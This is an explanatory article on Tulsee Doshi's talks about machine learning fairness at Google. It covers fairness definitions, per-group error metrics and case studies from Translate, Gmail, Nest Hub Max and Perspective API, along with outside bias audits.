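# Tulsee Doshi's talks on machine learning fairness in Google products

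## The talks and how they define fairness

Machine learning fairness is the practice of building and checking products that use machine learning so that they work well for all their users and do not exclude, stereotype or offend some of them. A machine learning system learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so gaps or prejudices in the examples can reappear in the product. Tulsee Doshi led Google's product work on fairness. In public talks between 2019 and 2021, she explained how teams at Google looked for such problems and what they did about them.

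Doshi studied symbolic systems and computer science at Stanford University. She worked on YouTube's recommendations team before becoming product lead for Google's machine learning fairness effort, according to the speaker biographies for Doshi and Greer's *Build more inclusive TensorFlow pipelines with fairness indicators* (2019). In an interview that Google published, she described the job as making sure that people have good experiences with the company's products and do not feel excluded or stereotyped. By 2021 she was head of product for a larger organisation, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. Analytics India Magazine's *Interview with Tulsee Doshi, Google Head of Product* says the organisation had more than 100 researchers and engineers and credits Doshi with over 30 launches, but does not list them. She is now Senior Director and Head of Product for the Gemini Model, Google's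 foundational language model, at Google DeepMind, according to her Google author page, *Tulsee Doshi*, which links to Doshi and Popa's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (2026).

### Four talks and their records

| Event | Date | Audience | Co-speaker | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google I/O | May 2019 | Software developers | Jacqueline Pan | Captions of the talk |
| TensorFlow World | 30 October 2019 | Developers who work on machine learning | Christina Greer | Abstract and biographies |
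| AI DIET World | October 2021 | Online conference audience | None | Rough machine transcript |
| Talk for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Not stated | Followers of the ACM, a computing society | None named | Blurb and chapter titles |

The I/O talk is by far the best documented. VoiceTube, a language-learning site, reposted its captions, which show that Pan, then lead program manager for machine learning fairness at Google, gave the opening part and Doshi gave the rest. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the talk, *Machine Learning Fairness* (2020), matches the captions on the main lessons but not on every detail, and the captions are more reliable where the two differ. According to the summary, for example, a Google camera worked well only for certain families, but in the captions Doshi describes this as a risk that the team recognised while building the camera.

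The abstract for Doshi's talk at TensorFlow World, a conference about Google's machine learning software, lists case studies from Google products and the launch of Fairness Indicators, a tool that computes error rates for each group. Doshi had told the I/O audience in May to expect the tool later that year. The abstract does not include the case studies' findings.

The transcript of Doshi's AI DIET World talk, *Building Responsible & Inclusive Products* (2021), is complete enough to follow her argument. But the transcription software turned "Tulsee Doshi" into "Josh Doshi" and "model cards" into "model cars", so individual words and figures need checking against another source. The ACM talk is harder to use. Its entry in the Class Central course directory, *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tulsee Doshi*, has chapter titles such as "Counterfactual Fairness" and "Equality of Opportunity",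 which identify the subjects but not what she said about them. The entry is undated, and the job title it lists for her, which she held in 2019, is only weak evidence of the year.

### Why each product needs its own definition

Pan said at I/O that "there is no standard definition of fairness," whether people or machines make the decisions. Her first examples did not involve machine learning. She said that regulators did not require crash-test dummies with a female body type until 2011, and that women drivers were more likely than men to be severely injured in an accident. Manufacturers also long sold Band-Aids only in soft pink. Both problems could have arisen without anyone intending harm. Pan drew a rule of thumb from these examples, that a product meant for wide use should not fail people because of something they cannot change. This would be too narrow as a definition even for Google,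 whose own principle on bias also covers income and political belief, which can change.

Doshi took the same line as Pan. In the Google interview she named the question of how one defines what is fair as one of the main challenges of the work, and she told Analytics India Magazine that a consistent set of metrics can serve certain types of use but should come with user research and testing. Her fullest argument, in the 2021 talk, concerns remedies more than definitions. She went through the stages by which a recommendation system comes to show something to a user:

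1. The team collects data, for instance on what people watch or click.
2. The team labels the data. In a recommender the label may simply be whether a user engaged with an item.
3. The team trains a model on the labelled data.
4. The system filters and ranks items by the model's output, and the product displays them.
5. Users respond to what they see, and their behaviour becomes new data for the first stage.

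Bias can enter at any of these stages. A team may collect data from too narrow a set of people, or label it carelessly. The last stage also affects the next round of data. If the system ranks an item low, few people see it or click on it, so the new data makes it look unpopular. For this reason, Doshi argued, no single fix will work for every product. One product may need more varied training data, another a rule about what the system may suggest, and another a different screen design.

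This is a good argument against a universal remedy, but it does not by itself show that fairness lacks a standard definition. Even if everyone defined fairness as equal error rates, teams would still need different fixes because the errors would arise in different places. The case for several definitions has to rest on two other points, that products can do people different kinds of harm and that reasonable definitions can conflict. Doshi made the first point at I/O, where she said that different concerns may require different metrics even within one product.

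If each product has its own definition of fairness, a team could pick the one its model already meets. Google's safeguard, as Doshi described it in 2021, was a shared vocabulary and a review process. Reviewers identified which of the company's AI principles a proposed launch touched, looked at precedents, consulted internal experts and outside advisers, and examined the metrics. They could then approve or block the launch. A listener objected in the chat that people can use the same vague term to mean different things. Doshi agreed, and said Google was addressing the problem through case studies, training, and work with groups such as YouTube, Photos and Pixel to define the terms for their products. She didn't say how often reviewers had blocked a launch, so it is unclear from the talk how strong a check the process was.

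In her I/O talk, Doshi drew lessons about data, measurement and design. She began with data, saying that a team should train and test its model on examples that represent the people who will use the product. She warned that a varied group of users does not guarantee varied data, and said the team should also ask whom the product fails to reach and how the data will change over time. Even a perfectly balanced dataset may produce an unfair model, and a team seldom knows at the outset what its data lack, so her lesson on measurement was "Test early and test often." This includes numerical measures, user research and deliberate attempts to make the product misbehave, and the lesson also covers changes in how the team trains the model. Measurement cannot give a model information that only the user has. For example, a translation system cannot know a friend's gender when the sentence gives only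 a name. In such cases, she said, the design of the product should let the user choose.

By 2021 Doshi had shifted her focus from single products to the whole company. Her lessons were to build a shared vocabulary, make fairness work easier for teams to adopt, and hold teams accountable.

### Slices, errors and two kinds of harm

A small invented example can explain a few terms that the measurements in the talks depend on. A website runs a filter on its readers' comments. The filter scores each comment from 0 to 1, and the site removes every comment that scores above a threshold of 0.7. The site's staff want to know whether the filter handles comments about religion A and religion B equally well. They gather 200 comments that mention A and 200 that mention B, read them, and judge 160 in each set harmless and 40 harmful. Each set is a slice, a subset of the data on which the staff evaluate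 the filter separately.

| | Slice A | Slice B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments that the filter removed | 8 of 160 (5%) | 32 of 160 (20%) | 40 of 320 (12.5%) |
| Harmful comments that the filter missed | 10 of 40 (25%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |

The percentages in the upper row are false positive rates, the share of harmless items that the model wrongly flags. Those in the lower row are false negative rates, the share of harmful items that it misses. Someone who looked only at the right-hand column would see a mediocre filter and nothing unfair about it. The slices reveal that a harmless comment about B is four times as likely to disappear as a harmless comment about A. (They sort comments by the religion that the text mentions, which need not be the religion of the writer.)

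If the staff raised the threshold to 0.9, the filter would remove fewer harmless comments but let through more harmful ones, and the gap between A and B might grow or shrink. A comparison at one threshold can therefore mislead. Doshi told the I/O audience that Fairness Indicators would compare each slice with a baseline, such as the overall average, at several thresholds. It would also supply confidence intervals, which are ranges that help to separate a real gap from one that chance could produce. These matter most for small groups, for which a team may have few examples.

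Doshi used the term disproportionate performance for a gap like the one between A and B, where the model makes more errors for one group than for another. She distinguished it from representational harm, in which an output carries an offensive stereotype or association. If the filter gave a high toxicity score to a plain statement that someone belongs to religion B, the person who saw the score might well take offence, even if the filter had handled thousands of other comments correctly. Error rates rarely reveal such cases, because one bad output in a hundred thousand hardly changes an average. Testers have to search for them, for example with a counterfactual test, which changes only the identity word in a sentence and checks whether the score changes. Doshi's own example at I/O came from Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, and she used it to show that one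 product can have both problems.

Researchers use several formal criteria to define equal treatment of groups. The captions of the I/O talk do not define these criteria, but three of them matter for what Google did later. Demographic parity requires a model to flag every group at the same rate. The invented filter fails this test because it removes 19% of the comments about A and 31% of those about B. Equality of opportunity requires one kind of error rate to be equal across groups. If the staff chose false positives, the filter's rates of 5% and 20% would have to match. Calibration requires a given score to mean the same likelihood of harm in every group, so a comment with a score of 0.8 would be equally likely to be harmful whether it mentioned A or B.

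### What the talks rest on

Both Pan and Doshi tied their work to the AI principles that Google published in 2018. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* reprints them in short form: seven objectives, followed by four kinds of application that the company promised not to pursue. The second objective was to "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias," which Google explained as avoiding unjust impacts on people, especially impacts related to sensitive characteristics such as race, ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, nationality, income, ability, and political or religious belief.

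The list gave product teams some idea of which slices to examine, but the words "unfair" and "unjust" did not clarify the definition of fairness beyond what Pan had found. Doshi acknowledged this in 2021, when she called the principles a valuable scaffold but very generic, and said that they do not prescribe how a team should meet them.

Google revised its AI principles on 4 February 2025, so the principle Pan paraphrased at I/O is no longer in force. Press coverage focused mostly on the removal of promises about weapons and surveillance, as in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The commitment on bias survives in a shorter form. Google's current *AI Principles* mention it at the end of a point about using design, testing, monitoring and safeguards to "mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes and avoid unfair ..." ConductAtlas' *Avoid unfair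 bias in AI systems*, a record from a service that tracks companies' terms, shows the same wording on 24 September 2026. Bias no longer has its own objective, and the point that mentions it does not list sensitive characteristics. A change of wording is weak evidence about practice, though, and Google's teams may examine the same slices as before.

The talks consist largely of stories about single products, in which a team noticed or foresaw a fault and then changed the data, the model or the interface. For Perspective API, Doshi also showed error rates by identity term for an early and a later version of the model, though she noted that these came from short artificial sentences. She said the training methods had proved valuable inside Google but gave no measurements. Most of the evidence comes from Google itself, which chose the cases and the metrics and, in most cases, was the only one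 with access to the data. Perspective API is the main exception, because Google let people outside the company submit sentences to it, and one of those users found the fault that Doshi described.

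## What the product cases show: images, translation and email

Doshi's examples from Google's products differ in where the problem arose and where the team fixed it. They are good evidence about causes, because one real case is enough to prove that a fault can arise at a certain point. They are weaker evidence about whether the fixes worked, because showing that requires the same measurement before and after the change. Doshi gave no such measurements for the products in this section, though Google's engineers published some for Google Translate.

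### Changes to the data

In the game Quick, Draw!, a player sketches an everyday object and a model guesses what it is. The sketches also serve as training data. The team expected varied drawings because people all over the world could play. But most players who drew a shoe drew the same kind, and the model failed to recognise others. Google Design's *Fair Is Not the Default*, an essay by a company designer, identifies the usual drawing as a sneaker and gives high heels as an example of a shoe the model missed.

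In the I/O talk, as captioned by VoiceTube, Doshi offers two explanations. Players may have thought of the same shoe first, or the people who chose to play may have been an unrepresentative group. New players would help if the group was unrepresentative, but if people tend to think of sneakers first, new players would mostly draw more of them, and the team would have to ask for high heels by name. According to a Google Design essay, the team sought out the kinds of example it lacked and performance "improved dramatically", but the essay gives no error rate for either version.

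The Google Clips camera picked out memorable moments from live video and saved them as short moving pictures. While building it, the team realised that a model trained on only certain types of families would recognise only those families, so they collected data around the world from different families, in different surroundings and lighting. They also used the data for testing, so that they could separately check the effect of conditions such as poor light. Because the team addressed the problem during development, there was no faulty version to compare with the finished one. They could have trained a second model on narrow data to measure how much the extra data helped, but Doshi mentioned no such comparison.

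Pan's example at I/O came from Open Images, a public dataset of labelled photographs. A classifier trained on it labelled some wedding photographs "wedding" but missed one that showed a tradition from another part of the world. She explained that some open datasets are geographically skewed because of where and how people collected them. Google responded with Open Images Extended, for which users of a crowdsourcing app photographed the world around them. Pan did not report whether a classifier trained with the new photographs recognised more weddings.

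In October 2018 Google released a Data Card for the new set, a document that records who collected the data, how, and for what uses. The card disclosed that 80% of the images came from India. The dataset was meant to correct one geographic skew but had another, so someone who used it for testing could easily misread the result. Suppose a model labels 90% of the Indian images correctly and only 50% of the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 82%, which seems respectable but is a poor guide to how it performs in most countries. The card gives users the information they need to correct for the skew, and Doshi suggested that they might add images from elsewhere.

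### Changes to the data and the model

Nest Hub Max is a smart display with a camera. Its Face Match feature recognises members of a household and shows each of them their own calendar or messages. The feature can fail to recognise the device's owner or mistake someone else for the owner, and Doshi said in 2021 that the team cared about both easy access and security. She told Analytics India Magazine that her face unlocks her mother's iPhone, which is an example of the second kind of error. She did not present this as proof of bias, but if such errors fell mostly on certain groups, those groups would have less secure devices.

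Doshi said the team collected more training data for Nest Hub Max and improved the model's performance across skin tones, perceived genders and combinations of the two. *Nest Hub Max*, a 2020 Google case study, describes rounds of testing with a diverse group of people but gives no error rates.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit from outside Google, shows why the combinations matter. The researchers tested three commercial systems that label a face as female or male, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. The researchers then counted the faces that each system labelled wrongly.

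| System | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Face++ made almost no mistakes on darker-skinned men but mislabelled more than a third of darker-skinned women. A test by skin type alone would have shown a 16.5% error rate for darker-skinned people, hiding that nearly all the errors were on women.

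Photo quality cannot fully explain the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked the results for the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and included people with lighter and darker skin. On that subset, Microsoft's system mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else.

The researchers did not test Google, which had no publicly available gender classifier at the time. Labelling a face as female or male is also a different task from telling one person from another, which Face Match has to do. The audit therefore provides no evidence on how well Nest Hub Max performed. It does support Doshi's point about combinations, and it appears in Class Central's chapter list for her ACM talk.

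The day before Doshi's 2021 talk, Google announced Real Tone, a set of changes to the camera on its Pixel phones. The team improved face detection across skin tones and adjusted the automatic white balance, exposure and handling of blur. It also brought in photographers and other image experts known for their pictures of people of colour, who pointed out where the camera was failing. Doshi later named the project as the example of what she hoped Google's product development would become, and added that much work remained. She reported neither an error rate nor side-by-side comparisons by people who didn't know which camera had taken each picture. The comparisons would be better evidence, because how well a portrait shows someone's skin is partly a matter of taste and an error rate would not be enough to judge it.

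Any such test also needs a way to sort people by skin tone. Buolamwini and Gebru had noted that the Fitzpatrick scale leans towards lighter skin, with three of its six types applying to people perceived as white. Google also identified the scale as a problem, according to Biometric Update's *New Google photo software designed to see more skin tones*. In May 2022 it released a broader alternative, the Monk Skin Tone Scale. In Biometric Update's *Expanded skin tone scale released by Google to help reduce bias*, Doshi praised the new scale but cautioned that a company could still go wrong if it had too little data for some tones, or if lighting or human judgement varied between its datasets.

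### Removing gendered suggestions from Gmail

Gmail's Smart Reply suggests a few short answers to an incoming email. In Doshi's example, a correspondent asks whether an engineer took a vacation, and the suggested answer treats the engineer as a man. Smart Compose, which finishes sentences as a Gmail user types, similarly assumed that an investor was male, as KPBS's *Google Tweaks Email Program That Assumed An Investor Was Male* (2018) recounts. Google stopped Smart Compose from suggesting gendered pronouns because it considered the risk of a wrong guess too high, according to Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*. Doshi described the same policy for Smart Reply.

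Google's staff gave two different reasons for removing gendered pronouns from Smart Compose's suggestions. Paul Lambert, a Gmail product manager, said that a team of about 15 people had tried to remove the bias but could not get the system to predict gender accurately enough, according to TechSpot's *Google is afraid of assuming your gender with Gmail's Smart Compose feature*. Doshi said in 2021 that a more accurate model was not necessarily the answer, because gender is not binary and the team did not want to perpetuate the idea that it is. Both reasons may be true, but only Lambert's would justify restoring the pronouns if a model became accurate enough.

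The pronoun filter needs a before-and-after test less than any other remedy in the talks. If it catches every gendered pronoun, no user will see a wrong one. Users also lose little, because the filter affects under 1% of suggestions, according to TechSpot. But it doesn't change what the model has learned about engineers and men, which could still show in words the filter doesn't cover.

A rule against gendered pronouns is also easiest to apply to short, generic replies. Google has since introduced a version of Smart Reply that uses its Gemini model to write more detailed answers based on the whole email thread (Google, 2024). If the thread makes clear that the engineer is a woman, avoiding "she" would make the reply awkward without preventing a wrong guess.

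### Offering two translations

Translation often requires choosing a gender. In Spanish, the friend in "Casey is my friend" must be either "amigo" or "amiga". Google Translate used to give only one answer, based on patterns in the hundreds of millions of translated examples it had learned from. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he", "she" or "it", but Google Translate used "he" in a sentence about a doctor and "she" in one about a nurse. Doshi said the team first looked at the data and the model. It then recognised that even a perfect model could not determine Casey's gender, and decided to show both forms and let the user choose.

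She told the I/O audience in May 2019 that this worked only for single words and in a few languages. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, shows that it already went a little further. Translate offered both forms for single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and also for phrases and sentences from Turkish into English. The Turkish sentences about the doctor and the nurse could therefore already produce two translations, but the English sentence about Casey could not. The Turkish system worked in three steps:

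1. A classifier judged whether the Turkish text left a person's gender open. Google estimated that this was true of about 10% of Turkish queries.
2. For those queries, the system produced a feminine translation, a masculine one and one with no gender specified.
3. A final check compared the feminine and masculine versions. If they differed in anything but gender, such as "really" in one and "actually" in the other, the user saw only the default translation.

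The last step was so strict that the system offered both forms for only about 60% of the queries that qualified. In April 2020 Google extended the feature to sentences translated from English into Spanish. It also introduced a new method, which replaced the Turkish system and extended the feature to translations from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English. In *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, Johnson (2020) explains that the new system makes one translation first. If this specifies a gender that the original left open, a second model rewrites it in the other gender. Because the second version starts from the first, the two are less likely to differ in unrelated wording.

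Johnson also measured how far each new system reduced the share of biased translations compared with the existing one, counting a translation as biased if it chose a gender that the source did not specify. For Turkish, the first remedy reduced the share by 60% and the second by 95%. If the old single-answer system had made an unsupported choice in 100 sentences, the first remedy would have left 40 of them and the second 5. For Hungarian, Finnish and Persian, the reduction was at least 90%.

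This is evidence that the remedy worked as intended, though Google ran the test itself. The measure records only how often the system chose a gender without grounds, and the sentences that still get one answer may be as stereotyped as before. Two forms also don't cover every case Doshi raised, since she said that Casey might be non-binary. Johnson wrote in 2018 that Google planned to address non-binary gender, but in June 2026 Google's help page for Translate described only feminine and masculine versions. These were available for single words in several languages, and for short phrases and sentences in fewer.

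People outside Google can test Translate more easily than a camera team's internal model, because anyone can submit sentences to it. Before Google's change, *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018) put American job titles into sentences in 12 gender-neutral languages and collected Translate's English versions. A more recent test reveals a fault that offering a choice of two forms would not fix. In *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, Kappl (2025) took 288 German sentences that state the person's gender, as "die Managerin" does for a female manager. She ran them through six systems into seven languages and checked whether the translations kept the gender.

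Google Translate did worst overall, although its average accuracy of 56% was less than a percentage point below Microsoft's. It preserved the gender in 66.8% of the sentences it translated into Spanish and 42.7% of those into Russian. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, preserved it in 95.8% and 55.4%. Google's system was more accurate for men than for women in all seven languages, and it did better when the person's gender matched the stereotype for the job. Kappl notes that the true accuracy may be higher because her software could not always identify the gender of a translated word. Even so, the pattern limits Doshi's lesson about letting the user decide, because the German sentence already specifies the gender and the error has to be fixed in the model.

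These results predate Google's move to Gemini for translation in December 2025. Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* (2026) describes the move as an improvement in output quality, but a newer kind of model does not necessarily remove the fault. *ConGA* (2026) tested two translation systems on English sentences that left gender open, and both chose masculine forms far more often than feminine ones. Google has meanwhile extended the choice it gives users. Sheets (2026), in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply*, announced that Translate would offer alternative wordings, with advice on when to use each.

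### Model Cards and launch reviews

Doshi's remaining remedies apply to how Google's teams work. A Model Card is a document that accompanies a model and describes its intended uses, its training and test data, its limits and its performance for different groups. At I/O she showed a draft card for Perspective API and a sample set of results for children, adults and older people. By 2021 she was reporting that product teams had found the cards much harder to produce than expected because they needed help assembling the documentation, so Google built a Model Card Toolkit to simplify the work.

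A model card with error rates for each version would provide the comparison that most of the product stories lack, but its value depends on which groups the team reports results for. If Face++ had published only one error rate for women and another for darker-skinned people, readers would have seen two moderately poor figures and missed that the system failed a third of the time for darker-skinned women.

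Reviewers could demand such figures in the launch reviews that Doshi described in 2021, since they examined metrics before approving or blocking a product. Inside Google, their decisions also became precedents for later reviews. The public record is less detailed. The Nest Hub Max case study lists what the team did under each of Google's AI principles, such as testing with diverse people to avoid bias and keeping Face Match off by default to protect privacy. These steps do not show how well the product recognised anyone. Doshi's own examples are all products that Google released, so they do not show what the reviews stopped.

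## Measuring bias in Perspective API

Perspective API is the only product for which Doshi showed the I/O audience measurements from before and after a remedy. Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, has offered it since 2017 to websites that want help moderating readers' comments. A site submits a text and receives a score from 0 to 1 estimating how likely readers are to find it toxic. The site then decides whether to remove the comment, send it to a moderator or do nothing. In *Conversation—AI*, a set of Jigsaw slides, Vasserman says the training labels are based on the question of whether a comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make you leave a discussion.

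### The user report and its cause

An outside user found that "I am straight" scored 0.04 for toxicity and "I am gay" scored 0.86, according to the captions at VoiceTube. A site that removed everything above 0.7 would have kept the first sentence and deleted the second. Well before the talk, Fortune (2017) had reported that phrases like "I am a gay black woman" received high toxicity scores. An unnamed person familiar with Jigsaw told the magazine that comments containing such phrases often contained swear words too.

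*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) quantifies this explanation. The researchers, all at Jigsaw, trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same proportion, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The word was therefore associated with toxicity in the data, but that association did not show whether a plain statement about oneself was toxic.

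This can happen even if the raters make no mistakes. According to Google's teaching page *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had checked the raters' labels and the model did well on its test data, but users still found the fault. Such a fault would barely show in an overall score. In a test set like the Wikipedia data, a model that wrongly flagged every harmless comment containing "gay" would lose only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

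### Why Doshi used two tests

Doshi's first test was counterfactual. "I am Muslim", "I am Jewish" and "I am Christian" should all receive the same score, and if they don't, the team has found a possible representational harm. The test needs no labelled comments and can expose a fault with a single pair of sentences. But a model that scored all three sentences at 0.86 would pass, although all three scores would be wrong. The test also doesn't measure how often the fault affects real comments.

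Her second test therefore measured error rates across a set of comments for each identity term, to see whether the model performed worse for some terms than for others. It counted both false positives and false negatives, so it would flag the model that scored everyone at 0.86. She still needed the first test because averages hide rare offensive scores.

Neither test shows who is harmed by an error, because that depends on how a site uses the scores. In an example from Dixon and colleagues, a model gives comments containing the word "gay" scores that are too high. If a site deletes high-scoring comments, people who use the word lose their comments. But if moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, those comments may be published first.

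### Three measures that need no threshold

Error rates also depend on the threshold, and each of Perspective's customers sets its own. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed measures that don't require choosing a threshold. These are probably the three metrics that the I/O captions mention but don't name, since the paper compares the same two versions of the model.

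All three build on the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that every such pair is in the right order, and 0.5 is what random scores would achieve. The researchers split the comments into a subgroup, such as those that mention gay people, and the background, which is everything else. They then computed the AUC on three different pairings:

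- **Subgroup AUC** compares harmful and harmless comments within the subgroup. A low value means that the model cannot tell them apart.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless subgroup comments with harmful background comments. A low value points to false positives for the subgroup.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmful subgroup comments with harmless background comments. A low value points to false negatives for the subgroup.

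Suppose two harmless comments that mention gay people score 0.86 and 0.10, and three harmful background comments score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. Pairing each harmless comment with each harmful one gives six pairs, and a pair is in the right order if the harmful comment scores higher. The comment at 0.10 scores below all three harmful ones, but the comment at 0.86 scores below only the one at 0.90. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the BPSN AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. No threshold can separate all the harmful comments from the harmless ones. A site that deleted comments scoring above 0.88 would keep both harmless comments but miss two harmful ones, while a site that lowered the threshold to 0.65 would catch all the harmful comments but also delete the harmless one at 0.86.

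The AUC measures can miss bias because they only measure whether harmful comments score higher than harmless ones. If harmless comments about gay people all scored 0.6, other harmless comments 0.1 and harmful comments 0.9, all three AUCs would equal 1, but a site with a threshold of 0.5 would delete every harmless comment about gay people. Borkan and colleagues therefore added another measure, the average equality gap, which compares the subgroup's harmless comments with the background's harmless comments, and does the same for harmful ones. If the model treats the two groups alike, a random harmless comment from the subgroup should outscore a random harmless comment from the background half the time.

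### Changing what the model learns from

The simplest remedy Doshi described was to replace identity words with a generic tag. In "Some people are Indian", the team would replace "Indian" so that the model's input showed that the sentence mentioned an identity but not which one. This guarantees equal scores for sentences that differ only in a listed word. Doshi objected that the model also loses useful information, because people use some identity terms mostly as insults. In addition, if comments that mention any identity are more often toxic than the rest, the model may learn to associate the tag itself with toxicity and give "I am gay" and "I am straight" the same inflated toxicity score.

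The alternative is to keep the words and add harmless examples that use them. Dixon and colleagues tested this by adding 4,620 extracts from Wikipedia articles, chosen to bring the share of toxic examples for each overused term down to the average. They balanced comments of similar length separately, because toxic comments tend to be short. They assumed the extracts were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were.

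Their experiment had a control, which is rare among the remedies in Doshi's talks. A second model received 4,620 randomly chosen extracts, to check whether any extra text would help. The researchers trained each model ten times and tested it on template sentences, such as "I am" or "I hate all" followed by an identity term. They then added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate. The total fell by 29% with the targeted extracts and rose by 5% with the random ones. The same total for false negatives fell by 16%, and the AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused much of the bias and that correcting it helps, at least on simple sentences like the templates.

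Project Respect, which Google launched in March 2018, collected statements that LGBTIQ+ people and their supporters made about themselves, a kind of text rarely found in encyclopedia articles. Some were collected at Pride events in Sydney, Auckland and San Francisco. Google's *Fairness matters* gives "I'm gay and I'm proud to be out" as an example. In *Interpreting Social Respect*, Hutchinson, Pittl and Mitchell (2019) used the statements to test versions 1 and 6 of Perspective's model. They located the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponded to a set of comments, and checked whether a shift in that direction raised the toxicity score. In version 1, both toxic and neutral online comments about LGBTIQ+ people raised the score. Version 6 distinguished between the two, and the Project Respect statements had much less influence on the score than in version 1. The researchers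 used the statements only to test the model, so the result does not show how much they help as training data.

Doshi described two more sources of examples. In active sampling, the team adds training examples of the kinds of text the model is least confident about. This would help more with borderline comments than with the original fault, because the score of 0.86 for "I am gay" was not a low-confidence one. The team can also write synthetic sentences that begin with phrases like "I am" or "My friends are", which are easy to produce in any number and for any identity. She also mentioned two changes to the training method, adversarial training and MinDiff.

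### From version 1 to version 6

Doshi's charts at I/O showed large differences between identity terms for version 1 and much smaller ones for version 6. Borkan and colleagues published figures for both versions, calling the first release TOXICITY@1 and the latest at the time TOXICITY@6. Their synthetic test had 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, built from templates and 50 identity terms. The last two columns below restate the average equality gap as the percentage of comparisons in which a harmless sentence with the term outscored a harmless sentence without it. The ideal values are 1.00 for the BPSN AUC and 50% for the percentage.

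| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Outscored other harmless sentences, version 1 | Outscored other harmless sentences, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 100% | 95% |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 97% | 91% |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 91% | 82% |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 76% | 82% |

The BPSN figures support Doshi's account. Version 1 scored harmless sentences with "homosexual" higher than toxic sentences about other groups more than half the time, and version 6 seldom did. But in version 6, a harmless sentence with "gay" still almost always scored higher than a harmless one without it. The percentages show only the direction of the remaining differences, not their size, so version 6 may well have reduced them to a few hundredths. Even so, it did not give the equal scores that Doshi's counterfactual test requires.

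Doshi warned that bias can be much more complex in real comments than in these short synthetic statements. The test sentences may also have been too similar to the data used to reduce the bias. She attributed the improvement especially to synthetic examples and added data, and a model trained on sentences beginning with "I am" should do well on more of them.

Borkan and colleagues also tested both versions on real comments. Their dataset has 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that released its archive in 2017 with Jigsaw's sponsorship, according to TensorFlow. Raters labelled every comment for toxicity and 450,000 of them for the identities they mention. The imbalance that caused the original fault also appears in this dataset, where 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mention homosexuality.

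Both models did worse on these comments than on the templates, and their results varied more between groups. On comments under 100 characters, version 6 beat version 1 for most identities. It did not improve for comments about Black or Asian people, and the researchers note that Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups. The two versions differed much less on comments of all lengths, partly because the bias had been worst in short comments, where Jigsaw had added most of the new data. In the slides, Vasserman sums up the real-comment evaluation as "mixed results", a more cautious description than Doshi's remark at I/O that Google had seen progress on real comments.

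When Doshi spoke, Jigsaw was using the dataset for a public contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. Entrants' scores combined the overall AUC with the three bias AUCs for every identity, so a team could not win on general accuracy alone. More than 3,000 teams took part, according to Vasserman. The winners used BERT, a Google language model, and gave extra weight to training comments that mentioned identities.

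### What outside audits found

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 audit of five commercial moderation services: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Amazon Comprehend and Google's Natural Language API. The audit used four datasets, each balanced between hateful and harmless texts. Perspective's error rates varied greatly across the datasets.

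| Dataset | Kind of text | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Long comments, explicit hate | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| HateXplain | Short posts, explicit hate | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Real posts, implicit hate | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| ToxiGen | Partly machine-written, implicit hate | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Perspective did best on Civil Comments, the data that Jigsaw itself had sponsored and published. It missed three quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, many of which insult a group without slurs or swearing. This is partly because Perspective scores rudeness, and a bigoted remark can be polite. The threshold also contributed. Perspective usually ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.83 on ToxiGen, but it scored many of the hateful ones too low to be flagged.

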